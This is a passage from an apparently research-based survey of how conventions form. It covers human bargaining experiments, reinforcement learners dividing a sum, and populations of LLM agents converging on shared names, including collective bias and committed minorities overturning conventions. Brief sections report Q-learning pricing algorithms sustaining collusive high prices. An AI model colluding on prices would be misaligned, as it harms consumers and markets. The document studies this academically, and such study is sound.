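Without the guarantee, most students chose the equal division from the start, and all 70 pairs in the last five rounds agreed on it. The guarantee was a fairly small change in the payoffs, but it made choosing 50–50 worthwhile only if more than 60% of potential partners did the same. In the opening rounds, students on either side chose equal division at most 40% of the time, and by the end nobody chose it in 11 of the 12 sessions.

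Students without labels had no way to settle who should get 60 cents and who should get 40. They earned about 35 cents a round on average, compared with the 50 they would have earned by dividing equally. Labels helped five groups coordinate, but the favoured players in those groups earned between 6 and 14 cents more per round than the others.

Players sometimes fell far short of fully following these conventions. In the last five rounds of one session, column players chose the division that gave them 60 cents in 34 of 35 cases, but row players accepted 40 cents in only 18 of 35. In the other 17, row players chose 60 cents, which secured the guaranteed 30. Van Huyck and colleagues still count this as an unequal convention because each side's best reply was to follow it.

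The two sides' choices did not differ significantly in the opening rounds of any session, so the large later differences grew from small ones. This counts against the idea that unequal conventions need a strong initial bias, although the early difference was almost significant in two of the five sessions.

The early choices also helped predict the outcome. Van Huyck and colleagues used a simple model in which choices that earn more become more common, with each group's first five rounds as the starting point. The model correctly predicted which side would get more in all five sessions where a convention formed, but it wrongly predicted a convention in the other three. Some of those three might have formed one with more time, since another session had no convention after 45 rounds but reached one by round 70.

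All five unequal conventions favoured the column players, and the opening choices leaned the same way in seven of the eight sessions. This could be chance, since five results in the same direction would occur about once in 16 times if either side was equally likely to win. But something in the instructions or the payoff table might also have slightly favoured the column players. Labels may rarely be completely neutral in practice, but this kind of history dependence can appear even when they are not.

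### Training people to expect a division

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, gave groups different histories. They had 252 students at the University of Michigan play a demand game in 21 groups of 12. Players demanded lottery tickets, each of which gave a 1% chance of winning $10. The first player could get at most 10 tickets and the second at most 5, and everyone played both roles during the session.

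The students first played ten practice games against computer opponents whose demands moved gradually towards one of four divisions. They then played 40 games with one another. The table shows the distance in tickets between the average of the groups' median demands and the division they had trained on.

| Trained division | Tickets for the two players | Groups | Distance at the start | Distance at the end |
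|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian solution | 4.1 and 4.1 | 5 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.8 and 3.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 8.4 and 2.9 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Largest total | 9.9 and 2.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Training got groups to start close to any of the four divisions, but they did not stay at equal payoffs or at the largest total. By the end, a typical player could gain almost nothing, often less than a penny, by changing demands. The computer display encouraged this by showing players how much each demand would have earned against the others' latest choices. However, five more groups trained on equal payoffs without this indicator moved just as far away from them.

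Binmore and colleagues blurred the limit on what the two players could jointly claim, so that demands near it succeeded only with some probability. This removed most of the conventions of an ordinary demand game and left twelve pairs of demands at which neither player could gain by changing their own demand. These ranged from 6.3 and 3.6 tickets to 9.3 and 2.5. Equal payoffs and the largest total were both outside this range, so these results do not mean that equal payoffs are generally unstable in demand games.

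Payoffs limited where a group could end up, and its training influenced where it settled within that range. In the five groups that had trained on equal payoffs with the indicator, the first player's median demand ended up between 6.35 and 7.2 tickets. It was between 7.2 and 8.15 in the groups trained on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and averaged about 8.3 in those trained on the Nash solution. The median demands had settled by the last ten games, so the groups were no longer moving noticeably towards a common division.

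After playing, the students also said what division they thought was fair. A group's median answer closely matched what its members had recently demanded, and differences in those demands accounted for about 73% of the variation between groups. Among individuals, a person's own last demand accounted for only about 14% of the variation, so people with the same bargaining experience could still disagree about what was fair.

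## Reinforcement learners that divide a sum

Weisbuch's agents were simple reinforcement learners that kept scores of what their own demands had earned. In adaptive play, an agent sees what the other side demanded and can work out how any reply would have done, but a reinforcement learner usually finds out only what its own choice earned. The theory of long-run conventions applies to reinforcement learners only if its results still hold with this more limited information.

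### Exploration as an error rule

Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from choosing action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new situation s′, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, so an agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, the exploration rate, it chooses at random.

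Random choice at a fixed rate produces uniform errors. The main alternative is softmax choice, in which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/η), where Q is the action's estimated payoff. This produces logit errors. Some learners adjust their choice probabilities directly and receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for such learners the log odds z between two actions change at a rate proportional to D − ηz, where D is the difference in the actions' estimated values. If D stays constant, z settles at D/η, so the odds settle at exp(D/η), as under the logit rule.

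If the parallel were exact, the exploration rule would determine the division in the contract game. In the running example, where A values a share t at t and B values the rest at 2√(1 − t), A would get 0.618 of the resource in the long run if the learners explored at random, and 0.75 if they used softmax.

The value estimates fit the logit prediction, at least once they have settled. Suppose a learner with discount factor γ receives t each round under the convention and cannot condition its choice on earlier rounds. It values the usual contract at t/(1 − γ). It values any other contract at γt/(1 − γ), because it would get nothing for one round and then return to the convention. The difference is t for every γ, which is also what an erring agent loses in the contract game.

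### Where the parallel breaks down

Q-learners respond to running averages of their payoffs rather than to samples. In the game with demands of 30, 50 and 70, a learner at the equal split with α = 0.1 and γ = 0 has learned that asking for 50 brings 50 and asking for 30 brings 30. Each time its partner mistakenly asks for 70, the learner's estimate for 50 falls by a tenth. After five such clashes in a row, that estimate is 29.5, so the learner asks for 30.

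A learner used to getting 70 gives way after four clashes, when its estimate drops below the 50 it could get instead. At a learning rate of 0.01, it gives way after 34 clashes and the other learner after 51, while at 0.5 either learner gives way after one. A low learning rate therefore works much like a large sample, and the favoured side still gives way sooner.

In adaptive play, once one side lowers its demands, the other sees this and raises its own without any further errors. A Q-learning partner keeps asking for 50 and getting it, and must explore to find out that it could get 70. If its estimate for 70 starts at zero, it needs twelve successful tries before that estimate exceeds 50, while the learner that gave way needs only one successful try at 50 to go back to demanding 50. Counting the errors that make one side give way is therefore not enough to predict the long run.

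Programmers also often reduce exploration as training goes on. Suppose two agents each explore independently with probability 1/t in round t. Both keep exploring forever, but the expected number of rounds in which they explore together is only about 1.6, including the first round, when both are certain to explore. A change that requires both agents to explore in the same round may therefore never happen, however long they play.

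An agent that values future rounds may turn down a payoff now to get a better one later. Under the theory, this would count as an error, although it may be the agent's best plan. A high discount factor alone is not enough for this behaviour, because the agent must also be able to react to earlier rounds. In the demand-game example, a learner with γ = 0.9 but no information about earlier rounds still gives way after five clashes at the equal split. When it usually gets 70, it gives way after three clashes instead of four.

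### Patient learners in the ultimatum game

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, studied two Q-learners playing an ultimatum game over a total of 1. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chose one of the same numbers as the lowest offer it would accept. The players swapped roles every round and kept a separate table for each role. Each table covered nine situations, one for each combination of the last offer and threshold, so the players could react to the previous round. They started with random estimates and explored at a rate of 0.01. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, for 100 million rounds, then recorded choices over 1,000 rounds.

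Short-sighted best repliers would probably not sustain offers of 0.5 in this game. A responder who is offered 0.5 gets it whether its threshold is 0.5 or 0.3, so thresholds can drift down without reducing responders' payoffs, and proposers then do better by offering 0.3. Returning to offers of 0.5 is harder. If the thresholds a proposer sees are all either 0.5 or 0.3, it prefers to offer 0.5 only when at least two-sevenths of them are 0.5.

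The Q-learners mostly played fairly when they had a low learning rate (α) and a high discount factor (γ). At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, about 85% of offers and thresholds were 0.5, and nearly all the others were 0.3. To see why fairness failed at other values, Zheng and colleagues compared four settings at a higher exploration rate of 0.1.

| Learning rate | Discount factor | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
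| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers and thresholds of 0.5, with some of 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers and thresholds of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable, with frequent moves between fair and low offers |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept any offer, and proposers choose almost at random |

The researchers describe two phases of learning. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the players abandon overgenerous offers and combinations that fail to produce a deal. This leaves fair offers to demanding responders, and both low and fair offers to undemanding ones. The fair offers to undemanding responders do not last, because proposers learn that they can offer less. A responder that gets low offers may then try a threshold of 0.5. If the proposer responds by raising its offer, both players learn to stay at 0.5. Otherwise the responder returns to 0.3, and the low offer becomes established.

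A simple calculation, which ignores the alternating roles, shows why patience matters. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Refusing once and then getting 0.5 in every later round is worth 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5, and refusing is still better than accepting if it takes four refusals to get 0.5. With γ = 0.1, accepting is worth 0.33 and refusing once is worth only 0.06.

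The same calculation fits the results when Zheng and colleagues changed the low offer. Almost all play was fair when the low offer was 0.1, about 80% was fair when it was 0.25, and fair and low offers were about equally common when it was 0.45. At 0.45, a responder with γ = 0.9 gains nothing by refusing even once, because both plans are worth 4.5. Changing the high offer had little effect because the players soon stopped using it.

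The 85% figure mostly reflects how many runs ended in fair play, not the share of time that one pair spends at the fair division. Zheng and colleagues found that exploration rarely changed the players' preferences once these had formed. Even after 100 million rounds with constant exploration, the outcome depended on early events. The experiment therefore shows which division patient learners tend to reach first, but not which one they would use most in the very long run.

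Results were similar when roles were fixed or assigned at random. In a line of 50 agents who each played with two neighbours, more than 80% of choices were fair. But these agents kept separate tables for each neighbour, so the setup was closer to many pairs learning side by side than to a population developing a shared custom.

### What the proposer knows

The fair outcome also depends on what proposers can observe. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used the same three offers and learning settings, with fixed roles, and gave agents an extra reward whenever both received the same payoff. As the weight on this reward increased, the share of fair offers rose from about 85% to nearly 100%.

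Responders reacted less predictably. When the extra reward was 0.2 and had the same weight as money, proposers always offered 0.5, but most responders had a threshold of only 0.3. A low threshold does not reduce a responder's payoff if proposers do not exploit it, and it avoids a failed deal when a proposer tries a lower offer while exploring. When equality had a weight of 80%, most thresholds went back up to 0.5.

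In another version, the proposer cared only about its own payoff and could see only its own last offer. If the responder gave little or no weight to equality, almost all offers and thresholds fell to 0.3, even though both players still had a low learning rate and a high discount factor. This is probably because the proposer could no longer tell when the responder had raised its threshold. In most real negotiations, a proposer sees whether the other side accepts but not the lowest offer it would have accepted, so the original result may depend on the proposer having unusually good information.

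*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design in which agents on a grid learn whether to raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds. Low learning rates and high discount factors again generally led to fairer play, and the Q-learners were fairer than agents that imitated one another. Zheng, Ou and colleagues also acknowledge that other models of limited rationality might reproduce the same patterns, and that behavioural experiments have not yet adequately tested reinforcement learning as an account of how people decide.

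Greater patience can also make outcomes less fair. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) modelled proposers and responders who follow fixed rules for reacting to a partner's last move. The agents do not learn during play, but more successful rules spread through each population. Offers and demands are either 0.5 or 0.05.

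A responder might first demand 0.5 and then, in each later round, demand whatever the proposer last offered. A proposer who always offers this responder 0.05 gets nothing in the first round and 0.95 in every later one. If each round leads to another with probability δ, the proposer averages 0.95δ per round, compared with 0.5 from fair offers. Low offers therefore earn more than fair ones when δ is above 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. In simulations with up to 100 agents on each side and strong selection, fair play became less common as δ rose, and in large populations it dropped suddenly near δ = 0.53.

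Patience helps whichever side can outlast the other. In *Decoding fairness*, a responder can refuse low offers until the proposer offers more, while in the model by Mandal and colleagues, a proposer can wait for an accommodating responder to lower its demand. The discount factor alone does not determine which of these happens.

### Stochastic stability for learning algorithms

These simulations do not establish which division is stochastically stable. Mathematical results exist for several kinds of reinforcement learner, but most are of little help in predicting which of many divisions will be selected.

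*Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (Chasparis, 2017) studies agents that keep a probability for each action instead of an estimate of its value. When an action earns a payoff u, the agent moves its probabilities towards always choosing that action, by a fraction equal to u times a fixed step size. The agent also chooses at random with a small probability. Chasparis proved that as random choices become rarer, the agents spend almost all their time in states where each keeps repeating one action. The theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions, provided every payoff is positive.

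The standard demand and contract games do not meet this condition, since disagreement gives a payoff of zero. They would meet it if disagreement gave a small positive payoff, but the theorem would still not select a division. Any positive payoff makes an agent more likely to repeat its last action, so two agents who both ask for 70 could become locked into doing so. A single random choice by one agent could also start a move to any combination that differs only in that agent's action. In the limit, play therefore spends a positive share of the time at every combination of demands, and the sizes of these shares depend on more than a count of errors. Chasparis suggests that further analysis could exclude combinations in which an agent would gain by changing its action. Every bargaining convention would still remain after that exclusion.

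*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) gives a stronger result for Q-learning in price competition between two firms that cannot base their prices on earlier ones. Without exploration, the firms can get stuck at any common price. With constant random exploration, only the competitive price is stochastically stable, because leaving it takes at least two errors while a series of single errors leads to it from anywhere else. In simulations, however, the time needed to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose, so high prices could last through any run of ordinary length.

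Xu and Zhao's games have only one equilibrium, so their proof does not show how Q-learners would choose among bargaining conventions. But their discussion supports the idea that the exploration rule matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, random exploration leads to mutual defection. Under softmax, errors become less likely as the gap between estimated values grows, and Xu and Zhao report that Dolgopolov proved this can make mutual cooperation stochastically stable.

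Softmax learning is harder to analyse because the estimates change while agents respond to them. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this as the main obstacle to extending results about logit errors to games in which the situation changes over time. The starting estimates can also affect the outcome. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that, with a suitable starting table of estimates, Q-learners that remember past play can stay close to a chosen pattern of payoffs with high probability. A programmer can therefore create a form of history dependence before the first round.

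The result that applies most directly to bargaining comes from *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026), which studied learners that also form beliefs about their opponents. These agents mostly choose good replies to their beliefs, keep their behaviour fixed for a while, and then test whether the beliefs fit what they observed. An agent replaces beliefs that fail the test. It sometimes replaces beliefs that pass, but less often when it expects a higher payoff. If all agents use the same exploration rule, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximately the equilibria in which the worst-off agent gets as much as possible.

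In the running example, this gives both sides a payoff of about 0.828, the egalitarian solution. The prediction is the same in the demand game, where Young's agents would instead reach the Nash solution and give A two-thirds of the resource. The results differ because an exploring agent draws entirely new beliefs, so one exploration can be enough to upset any convention. Which convention lasts therefore depends on the agent that explores most often, which is the one with the lowest payoff.

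A designer could favour one side by changing its exploration rule. If A's rule counted only half of A's actual payoff, A would explore more often and its predicted share would rise from 0.828 to about 0.944. But the theorem does not show that ordinary Q-learning would produce the same division, because it covers more sophisticated agents that model how others behave and test those models statistically.

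### An experiment that would test the prediction

No published study seems to have tested whether Q-learners, or learners that directly adjust their choice probabilities, reach the predicted long-run division in the Nash demand game or the contract game. Weisbuch's simulations come closest, but he did not measure how the time spent at each division changed as errors became rarer. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024), two players adapt their demands over a fixed number of rounds and also try to leave as little as possible unclaimed. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) lists two recent studies that apply stochastic stability to Q-learning, both about the prisoner's dilemma.

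The three-contract game that Naidu and colleagues used to illustrate intentional errors would make a good test. Its contracts pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. Suppose each side has ten agents, and each agent's best reply depends on what all ten agents on the other side do. The table gives the smallest total number of errors, and the smallest total payoff lost through errors, needed to reach each contract from both of the others.

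| Contract | Total errors | Total payoff lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 60 | 4 | 44 |
| 12 and 20 | 3 | 48 |
| 36 and 1 | 5 | 86 |

The 12–20 contract should prevail with random exploration because it requires the fewest errors, while the 5–60 contract should prevail with softmax because it requires the smallest loss. An experimenter could therefore test both the long-run prediction and the claim that the exploration rule changes it.

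The learners should start with γ = 0, a constant exploration rate and no information about earlier rounds. Equal numbers of runs should begin at each contract, with estimates that already support it. The main measurements would be the share of time spent at each contract and the time between changes of contract, at exploration rates of, say, 10%, 5% and 2%. Confirming the prediction would require the selected contract's share of time to rise towards 100% as exploration became rarer, whichever contract the runs started from. If runs that started from different contracts still differed at the end, they would have been too short to test the prediction.

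The waits should be manageable, at least for agents who make best replies. Three or more of ten agents on one side would name a given contract by mistake about once in 270 rounds at an exploration rate of 10%, and about once in 29,000 at 2%. Q-learners would probably take longer because their averages would change enough only if several such rounds occurred close together.

A second group of learners could see what every contract would have earned in each round and update all their estimates. If only this group reached the predicted contract, the limited feedback in ordinary Q-learning would probably explain the difference. The experimenter could then raise the discount factor and let agents observe earlier rounds, one at a time, to find out whether patience changes the division or only how long it takes to appear.

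## Language-model populations that settle on a shared name

Unlike a Q-learner, which a programmer can start with any estimates, including neutral ones, a language model comes with preferences from its training. An experimenter can measure these preferences but not simply remove them. Their influence is easy to see in the naming game, because every convention gives the same payoff.

### The naming game

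In each round of the naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a name from a short list. In most of the LLM experiments below, both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent remembers what it and its partners chose in its last few interactions, usually five. It does not see what the rest of the population is doing.

If a fraction b of its recent partners chose a certain name, an agent that chooses this name can expect

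100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50

points. The best reply is therefore the name that was most common among those partners. Any name can become the convention, and all of them pay 100 points per interaction.

Players in the contract game also gain only by naming the same thing, but they prefer different divisions. In the naming game, all conventions pay each player the same, so the game cannot show whether a population would select the Nash solution or the egalitarian one. In theory, the names are interchangeable if errors are uniform, so each of ten names should prevail equally often in the long run. If some names prevail more often, the cause must be how the agents choose rather than their payoffs.

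### Consensus and collective bias

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had populations of 24 agents play this game with ten letters as the names. Each population consisted of copies of one model. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population. The populations still settled on a shared name with all four models tested, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. Each agent played once or twice per round on average. Populations of up to 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of rounds.

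Populations settled on some letters more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred it from the start. But populations of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents also favoured some letters when the agents' first choices among ten letters showed no significant preference. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. They had only 20 to 40 runs per model, so the exact share of runs that settled on each letter is uncertain.

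To find the source of the bias, the researchers examined the first choices of Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. A difference appeared by the third interaction. The table shows the memories in which one earlier partner had chosen Q and the other M.

| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
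|---|---|---|
| Agent Q, partner M | Agent M, partner Q | 55% |
| Agent M, partner Q | Agent Q, partner M | 85% |
| Agent Q, partner Q | Agent Q, partner M | 94% |
| Agent M, partner M | Agent M, partner Q | 16% |

If the model had no bias between the letters, the first two percentages would add up to 100, and so would the last two. They add up to 140 and 110, so both pairs show a bias towards M.

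Both letters are best replies in all four of these situations. When both earlier partners had chosen the same letter, the model chose it too about 99% of the time or more. The bias at this stage therefore comes mainly from how the model breaks ties, and very little from errors. Once an agent remembers five partners, a tie between two names is impossible, but by then M already has a lead. Agents that have seen M more often also choose it more often, so their partners see it more often too.

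### From a language model to a table of probabilities

Running a language model for every choice takes too much computation in very large populations. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) avoided this by recording in advance how likely each model was to choose each word. With two words and a memory of up to five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so the researchers prompted each model with every state. Their simulated agents then looked up the recorded probabilities, and the results closely matched those of direct runs with the models.

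They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven word pairs, including *her* and *his*, *old* and *young*, and *White* and *African*. As before, each population consisted of copies of one model.

Interaction could create a preference where a model's first choice was neutral, or strengthen or reverse an existing one. Individual Llama agents preferred *straight* to *gay*, for example, but populations of six or more usually settled on *gay*. Populations of 24 QwQ-32B or Phi-4 agents tended to settle on *her*, and those of GPT-4o or Llama agents on *his*, although the four models' first choices were nearly the same.

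The preference for one word grew with population size. Flint and colleagues call the word that wins more often the strong word and the other the weak word. GPT-4o favored neither *White* nor *African* in its first choice, but *African* became the strong word. The last column of the table comes from a calculation explained below.

| Agents | Runs won by the strong word | Simple calculation |
|---|---|---|
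| 3 | 59.9% | 64% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

### Chance in small groups, basins in large ones

In a group of three, a couple of accidental matches can fill most of the agents' memories with the same word. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) calls this process drift. Agents learn from one another's randomly sampled choices, so a word that gets ahead by luck is more likely to be chosen again. The paper also reports that, in a naming game without explicit rewards, drift weakens as populations grow.

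A simple model of this averaging gives percentages close to those for GPT-4o. Suppose the population acts as if each agent independently had a 60% chance of leaning towards the strong word, and the word with more support wins. In a population of N agents, chance typically moves the share of support by about 50/√N percentage points. This is 29 points for three agents, enough to overturn a 60–40 lead quite often, but only 1.6 points for 1,000. The 60% was chosen to fit the results, not measured, and the actual lean must develop during the first few interactions because the first choice was neutral.

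Flint and colleagues' own explanation for large populations uses a mean-field equation, which ignores chance and follows the average change. Let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term counts agents who leave state k when they interact, and the second counts those who enter it. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then ends up in state k. The model's 1,365 choice probabilities determine every Pₖ(i, j).

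The equation usually leads to consensus on one of the two words. The starting points that lead to a given word form its basin of attraction. Every population starts with empty memories, so all runs begin at the same point. In a small population, chance can carry a run into either basin. A large population stays close to the path given by the equation, so all its runs end in the same basin.

In some cases, consensus on the weak word is also stable. A large population that starts with that consensus keeps it, but one that starts with empty memories never reaches it. The outcome then still depends on the starting point, but no longer on early chance events.

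The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two agents are enough for Llama with *short* and *tall*, while QwQ-32B populations choosing between *Black* and *White* can still go either way at sizes up to about 10,000. Large Llama populations do not reach consensus on *old* and *young* or on *less* and *more*. For *less* and *more*, the equation shows that consensus on either word is unstable.

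### The first convention and the lasting one

Flint and colleagues stopped each run when 98% of recent interactions had matched, or after 1,000 rounds. The percentages above therefore measure how often each word was the first to become the shared name, not how much time a population would spend using it in the long run.

Chance has much less effect once a population has reached a convention. Agents' memories are short and mixed at first, but later they all agree, so it takes several errors to change an agent's preference. Suppose each agent makes the best reply to its last five partners but errs 1% of the time. Under an established convention, an agent changes its preferred name only if at least three of those five partners erred. The chance of this is about 1 in 100,000, and even then the agent's next partners will probably bring it back to the convention.

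Some conventions collapsed without outside pressure. Ashery and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 populations abandon a weak letter and move to the strong one. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that Llama populations could not keep *her* as a convention when the alternative was *his*, or *short* when the alternative was *tall*. Once everyone uses one of these names, it earns the same payoff as any other, so it is a convention according to the payoffs, but the agents' choices make it unstable. None of these studies measured how long a population takes to move between two conventions that are both hard to leave. Using the stored probabilities, researchers could measure this with little computation by starting populations at each word and running them long after consensus.

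Such a test would also need a way to make errors rarer. The obvious way is to lower the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Models sample words by the logit rule, with the temperature as the noise level, but the scores they use come from training and may not reflect payoffs.

As a result, lowering the temperature can favour one name even though all names have the same payoff. Suppose the usual word's score is ahead by 5 under one convention and by 4 under the other. At a temperature of 0.5, errors occur about once in 22,000 choices under the first convention and once in 3,000 under the second, a ratio of about 7. At 0.25, the ratio is about 55. Bergin and Lipman warned about this situation, in which the long-run prediction depends on how quickly errors disappear under each convention.

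Temperature also affects how fast populations reach a first consensus, but the effect differs between models. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied a version of the game in which one agent proposes a word and the other accepts or rejects it. With 150 agents, a higher temperature slowed consensus for Llama 3.1 8B, made little difference for Mistral 7B and sped it up for Phi-3 14B. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents accepted words they already knew more often than at higher temperatures, yet about seven words were still in use after 90,000 interactions. De Nobili and colleagues attribute this to the long lists of words the agents had accumulated and still had to narrow down. Temperature therefore cannot simply be treated as the error rate in the theory.

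### When every copy changes at once

The theory assumes that agents err independently, which is why large changes take so long. If 24 agents each err 1% of the time, the chance that at least half of them err in the same round is about 2 in 10¹⁸. But when a company updates its model, all the copies change how they choose at the same moment.

In the results for *her* and *his*, QwQ-32B populations tend to settle on *her*, while Llama populations cannot sustain it. If an operator replaced QwQ-32B with Llama in a population that used *her*, the convention would probably collapse even if every agent kept its memory. A waiting time calculated from the old model's error rate would not account for the change of model. None of these experiments tested such a replacement.

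A convention could survive a model update if the agents' memories are full of one name and the new model follows its recent partners closely enough. This depends on which names the new model chooses when given the old model's memory states, which an operator could check before the update.

### Committed minorities

A convention can also change because some agents refuse to follow it. Ashery and colleagues started populations with every agent's memory full of one letter, then added agents who always chose the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest switched. The share required ranged from 2% for a weak letter in Llama 3 populations to 67% for a strong one in Llama 2 populations. Experiments with people have put the figure at about 25%.

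A rough calculation gives a benchmark for agents who always make the best reply to their last five partners. If a fraction q of all choices are for the new name, an uncommitted agent sees it at least three times out of five with probability

f(q) = 10q³ − 15q⁴ + 6q⁵.

If a share p of the population is committed to a new name, the population can stay mostly with the old one only if q = p + (1 − p)f(q) has a solution at a low value of q. That solution disappears when p exceeds about 16.5%, so in a large population of such agents, a committed minority of about one in six is enough to displace the old name, whichever name it promotes.

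Passaro and colleagues measured the shares needed in simulated populations of 10,000, using Flint and colleagues' choice probabilities. The table gives the median across word pairs for populations in which any agent can meet any other. It leaves out conventions that collapsed without any committed agents.

| Model | To overturn the strong word | To overturn the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
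| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |

Best repliers would have the same threshold for both words, so the differences within each row come from the models' preferences. GPT-4o is close to the benchmark for strong words, but QwQ-32B resists change far more than the payoffs justify.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar spread among smaller open-weight models. He tested committed minorities of 10% to 40% in populations of 24 agents. The convention switched at 20% with two models and at 30% or 40% with five. With two others, it survived every minority tested. Two more never formed a convention for a minority to overturn, and he did not run the test on the twelfth model.

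According to Passaro and colleagues, populations with more than two names may move between conventions by indirect routes, which change how many committed agents an attack requires. These routes resemble the small steps in Ellison's analysis of waiting times. *Indirect tipping* (2026) also reports that the critical share approaches the mean-field prediction as populations grow.

Unlike the errors in stochastic stability models, committed agents all choose the same name every time. Their critical share therefore measures how well a convention withstands an organised challenge, but not how long it would survive independent errors.

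### Networks and memory

In Ellison's ring, local interaction helped the better option spread quickly. But no name in the naming game has a payoff advantage that would help it spread from one group to the next, so neighboring groups can keep using different names.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) tested this with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight fixed networks in which every agent had three neighbours. In the four decentralised networks, any two agents were only a few links apart, while the four centralised ones had tighter clusters or longer paths between agents. Agents had a memory of two, five or ten interactions, and each of the 432 simulations ran for 1,600 interactions, or about 200 per agent.

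They defined settling time as the number of interactions after which the count of surviving names stayed close to its final level.

| Network type | Settling time, memory of 2 | Settling time, memory of 10 | Final match rate, memory of 2 | Final match rate, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 419 | 615 | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 926 | 190 | 94.2% | 89.1% |

Longer memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones almost five times faster. The centralised networks settled faster because their clusters quickly adopted separate names and kept them, without reaching consensus. In both types of network, longer memory left more names in use at the end. Agents that linked different clusters matched their partners less often, because their neighbours kept using different names.

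In Young's model, larger samples make a convention harder to leave. The same seems to be true of local conventions here, so a longer memory can preserve disagreement. The simulations were too short to show whether the population would eventually settle on one name.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two learning rules. A rule that predicts partners' choices from their recent behaviour fitted better than one based on the agent's own past rewards. The first rule is close to adaptive play, so LLM agents in this game resemble Young's agents more than Q-learners. When the researchers showed 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, those models made the same choice as Gemini in about 95% of cases.

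Networks have different effects in the much larger populations that Passaro and colleagues simulated. When each agent had only four neighbours, consensus took up to twelve times longer than in well-mixed populations, where any two agents could meet. But the sparse network let Llama populations agree on *old* or *young*, which they never did in well-mixed populations of the same sizes. This agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled neighbours before every interaction, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners again.

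The network occasionally changed which word won. With 100,000 GPT-4o agents, *she* won every run when any agent could meet any other, but *he* won every run when each agent had four neighbours. The strong word therefore depends on the network as well as the model.

Position mattered even more for committed agents. On a network where a few agents had many more links than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they had the most links, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links.

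### Did the convention emerge from interaction?

LLM agents might agree on a name for reasons that have little to do with learning from one another. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the code in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues reduced an agent's list of names to the last successful one, which made later matches more likely. They also objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to a range of models, most recognised that it was a coordination game and that repeating a successful choice is a good idea.

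The original researchers replied in 2025 that recognising the game is not enough to predict which name will win. All the models they asked also identified the game as one against a single partner. If agents had kept the first name that worked, the strategy the models gave for two players, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would not have reached consensus. The researchers also pointed out that committed minorities could overturn a convention, which would be hard to explain if agents were following a script towards a fixed outcome.

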